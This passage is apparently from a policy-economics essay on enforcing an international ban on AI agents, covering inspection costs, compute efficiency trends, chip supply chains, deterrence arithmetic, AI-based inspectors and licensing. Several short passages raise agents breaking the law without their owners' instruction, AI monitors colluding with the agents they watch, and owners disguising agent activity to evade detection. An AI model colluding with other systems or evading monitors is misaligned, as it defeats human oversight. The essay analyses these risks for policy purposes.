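A rich country could afford any of these sums. The larger costs would probably fall on private firms, which would have to keep records, check customers and give inspectors access to systems that hold trade secrets and personal data. Pol estimates that businesses worldwide spend over $300 billion a year on anti-money-laundering rules, about a hundred times the DEA's budget.

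An international inspectorate would also depend on governments paying their share. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* put unpaid contributions to the IAEA at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for 2025. In June 2026, the *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* expressed alarm that the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August. More than half of its members had not paid. A country that wanted weaker inspections of its AI industry could get them by paying late.

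### How agents differ from drugs

Much of what economists know about enforcement comes from drug markets, where sellers have to find customers. The police can pose as buyers, and an arrested customer can identify the dealer. A company, however, could use an agent entirely in-house and sell only the results, such as software or investment returns, so its customers might never know it had broken the law. Undercover purchases would then reveal little, and employees would be the most likely informants.

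AI software, unlike cocaine, also keeps improving. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. To keep preventing the training of such a model, regulators would have to reduce the permitted cluster size at the same rate. A limit of 16 chips would fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Progress can also come in jumps. The same research attributes about two years' worth of progress to the transformer, the architecture that most language models use.

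The draft treaty therefore restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues warn that without these restrictions, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think it would be wrong to monitor people's home computers. Anyone enforcing a ban on agents would face the same choice between restricting research and monitoring more and more machines.

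A ban would be easier to enforce because few companies control the supply of chips. Coca can grow in several countries and thousands of farmers plant it, but Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print these processors' circuits. Inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a data centre, but this would not account for chips that people already own or that smugglers have moved. China is also developing its own supply.

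Finally, an agent might break the law without its owner's instruction, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) illustrates. The deterrence model doesn't fit this case because it assumes that a person chooses to violate the ban. Here a penalty can only encourage owners to be more careful.

### Whether shared danger would stop people cheating

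MIRI argues that nobody has an interest in building a superhuman machine that goes rogue. If people understood the danger, the premium would be worth little to them, and a ban would need much less enforcement. Employees of a secret project would also have a reason to report it, because their own lives would be at risk.

This argument is much stronger when the danger is large and everyone agrees about it. Suppose an owner thinks an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone, and values their own life at $10 million. The danger reduces the owner's expected gain by only $1,000, because nearly all the expected harm falls on other people, so a $10 million premium would still be tempting.

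People also disagree about the danger. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A ban has to deter the people who worry least, since they are the most likely to break it. Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop, but they expect this to change if leaders come to understand the risk.

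In the model, a larger premium always requires a larger penalty, but a government can still deter a rich company that has more to lose than to gain. The view that no ban can hold against enough profit is more plausible when the violator has few assets, because the detection probability needed to deter it approaches 100 per cent as the premium grows. It is also more plausible when the violator is a powerful state that other countries dare not punish.

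### AI services as inspectors

AI services might greatly reduce the work of detecting agents. Drexler argues that criticism and monitoring by AI can strengthen human oversight. Inspectors could use these services to read computer logs, compare payments with declared activities and look for patterns that suggest a system is pursuing a long-term goal.

Suppose a million customers rent computing power and 100 of them each run an illegal agent. A service checks each customer's records for $5, finds 90 of the agents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the lawful customers. Human investigators then spend $2,000 on each of the roughly 10,000 flagged customers. The total is about $25 million, or $280,000 for each agent found. If better software reduced the false alarms to 0.1 per cent, the cost per agent would fall to about $80,000.

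If the detection probability were 90 per cent, an owner with a $10 million premium and $1 million of hiding costs would gain nothing from cheating, even without a fine. But the service can find agents only in records it has access to, and owners would move to computers outside the system. They could also use lawful AI services to make an agent's activity look ordinary, which would lower both the cost of hiding and the detection probability.

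AI monitors might also cooperate with the agents they are supposed to catch. Drexler considers collusion between AI systems fragile and easy to disrupt. Inspectors could, for example, give the same records to several independently built services and investigate when their answers differ. This would cost more than using one service, and it would fail if all the services missed the same violations.

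### Surveillance or licensing

Even if detection cost little, someone would have to watch what large numbers of lawful customers do with their computers. A government could use the same access to monitor journalists or political opponents. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their treaty could serve authoritarian ends. They reply that superintelligence would be worse, since it could give one to ten people unrivalled power. They also propose limits on inspectors' authority, international control and public reporting. Their reply is less persuasive for a ban that covers ordinary commercial agents, because a program that runs a small business does not threaten to give its owner that kind of power.

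Critics of a ban could therefore prefer licensing, which would let companies run agents if they accepted conditions such as insurance, activity logs and a reliable way to shut the system down. The premium for cheating would then be only the extra profit from running an agent without a licence rather than with one. If this were $2 million instead of $10 million, the fine needed at a 25 per cent chance of detection would fall from $26 million to $2 million. Firms would also have less reason to hide, so inspectors could concentrate on fewer violators.

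Scher and colleagues reject licensing for superintelligence because nobody, including regulators, knows how to make such a system safe. For weaker agents, the case for licensing depends on whether the licence conditions would prevent serious harm. Licensing would also require some surveillance to find people who ran agents without a licence. Like a tax, it would not satisfy people who think even one capable agent is too many.
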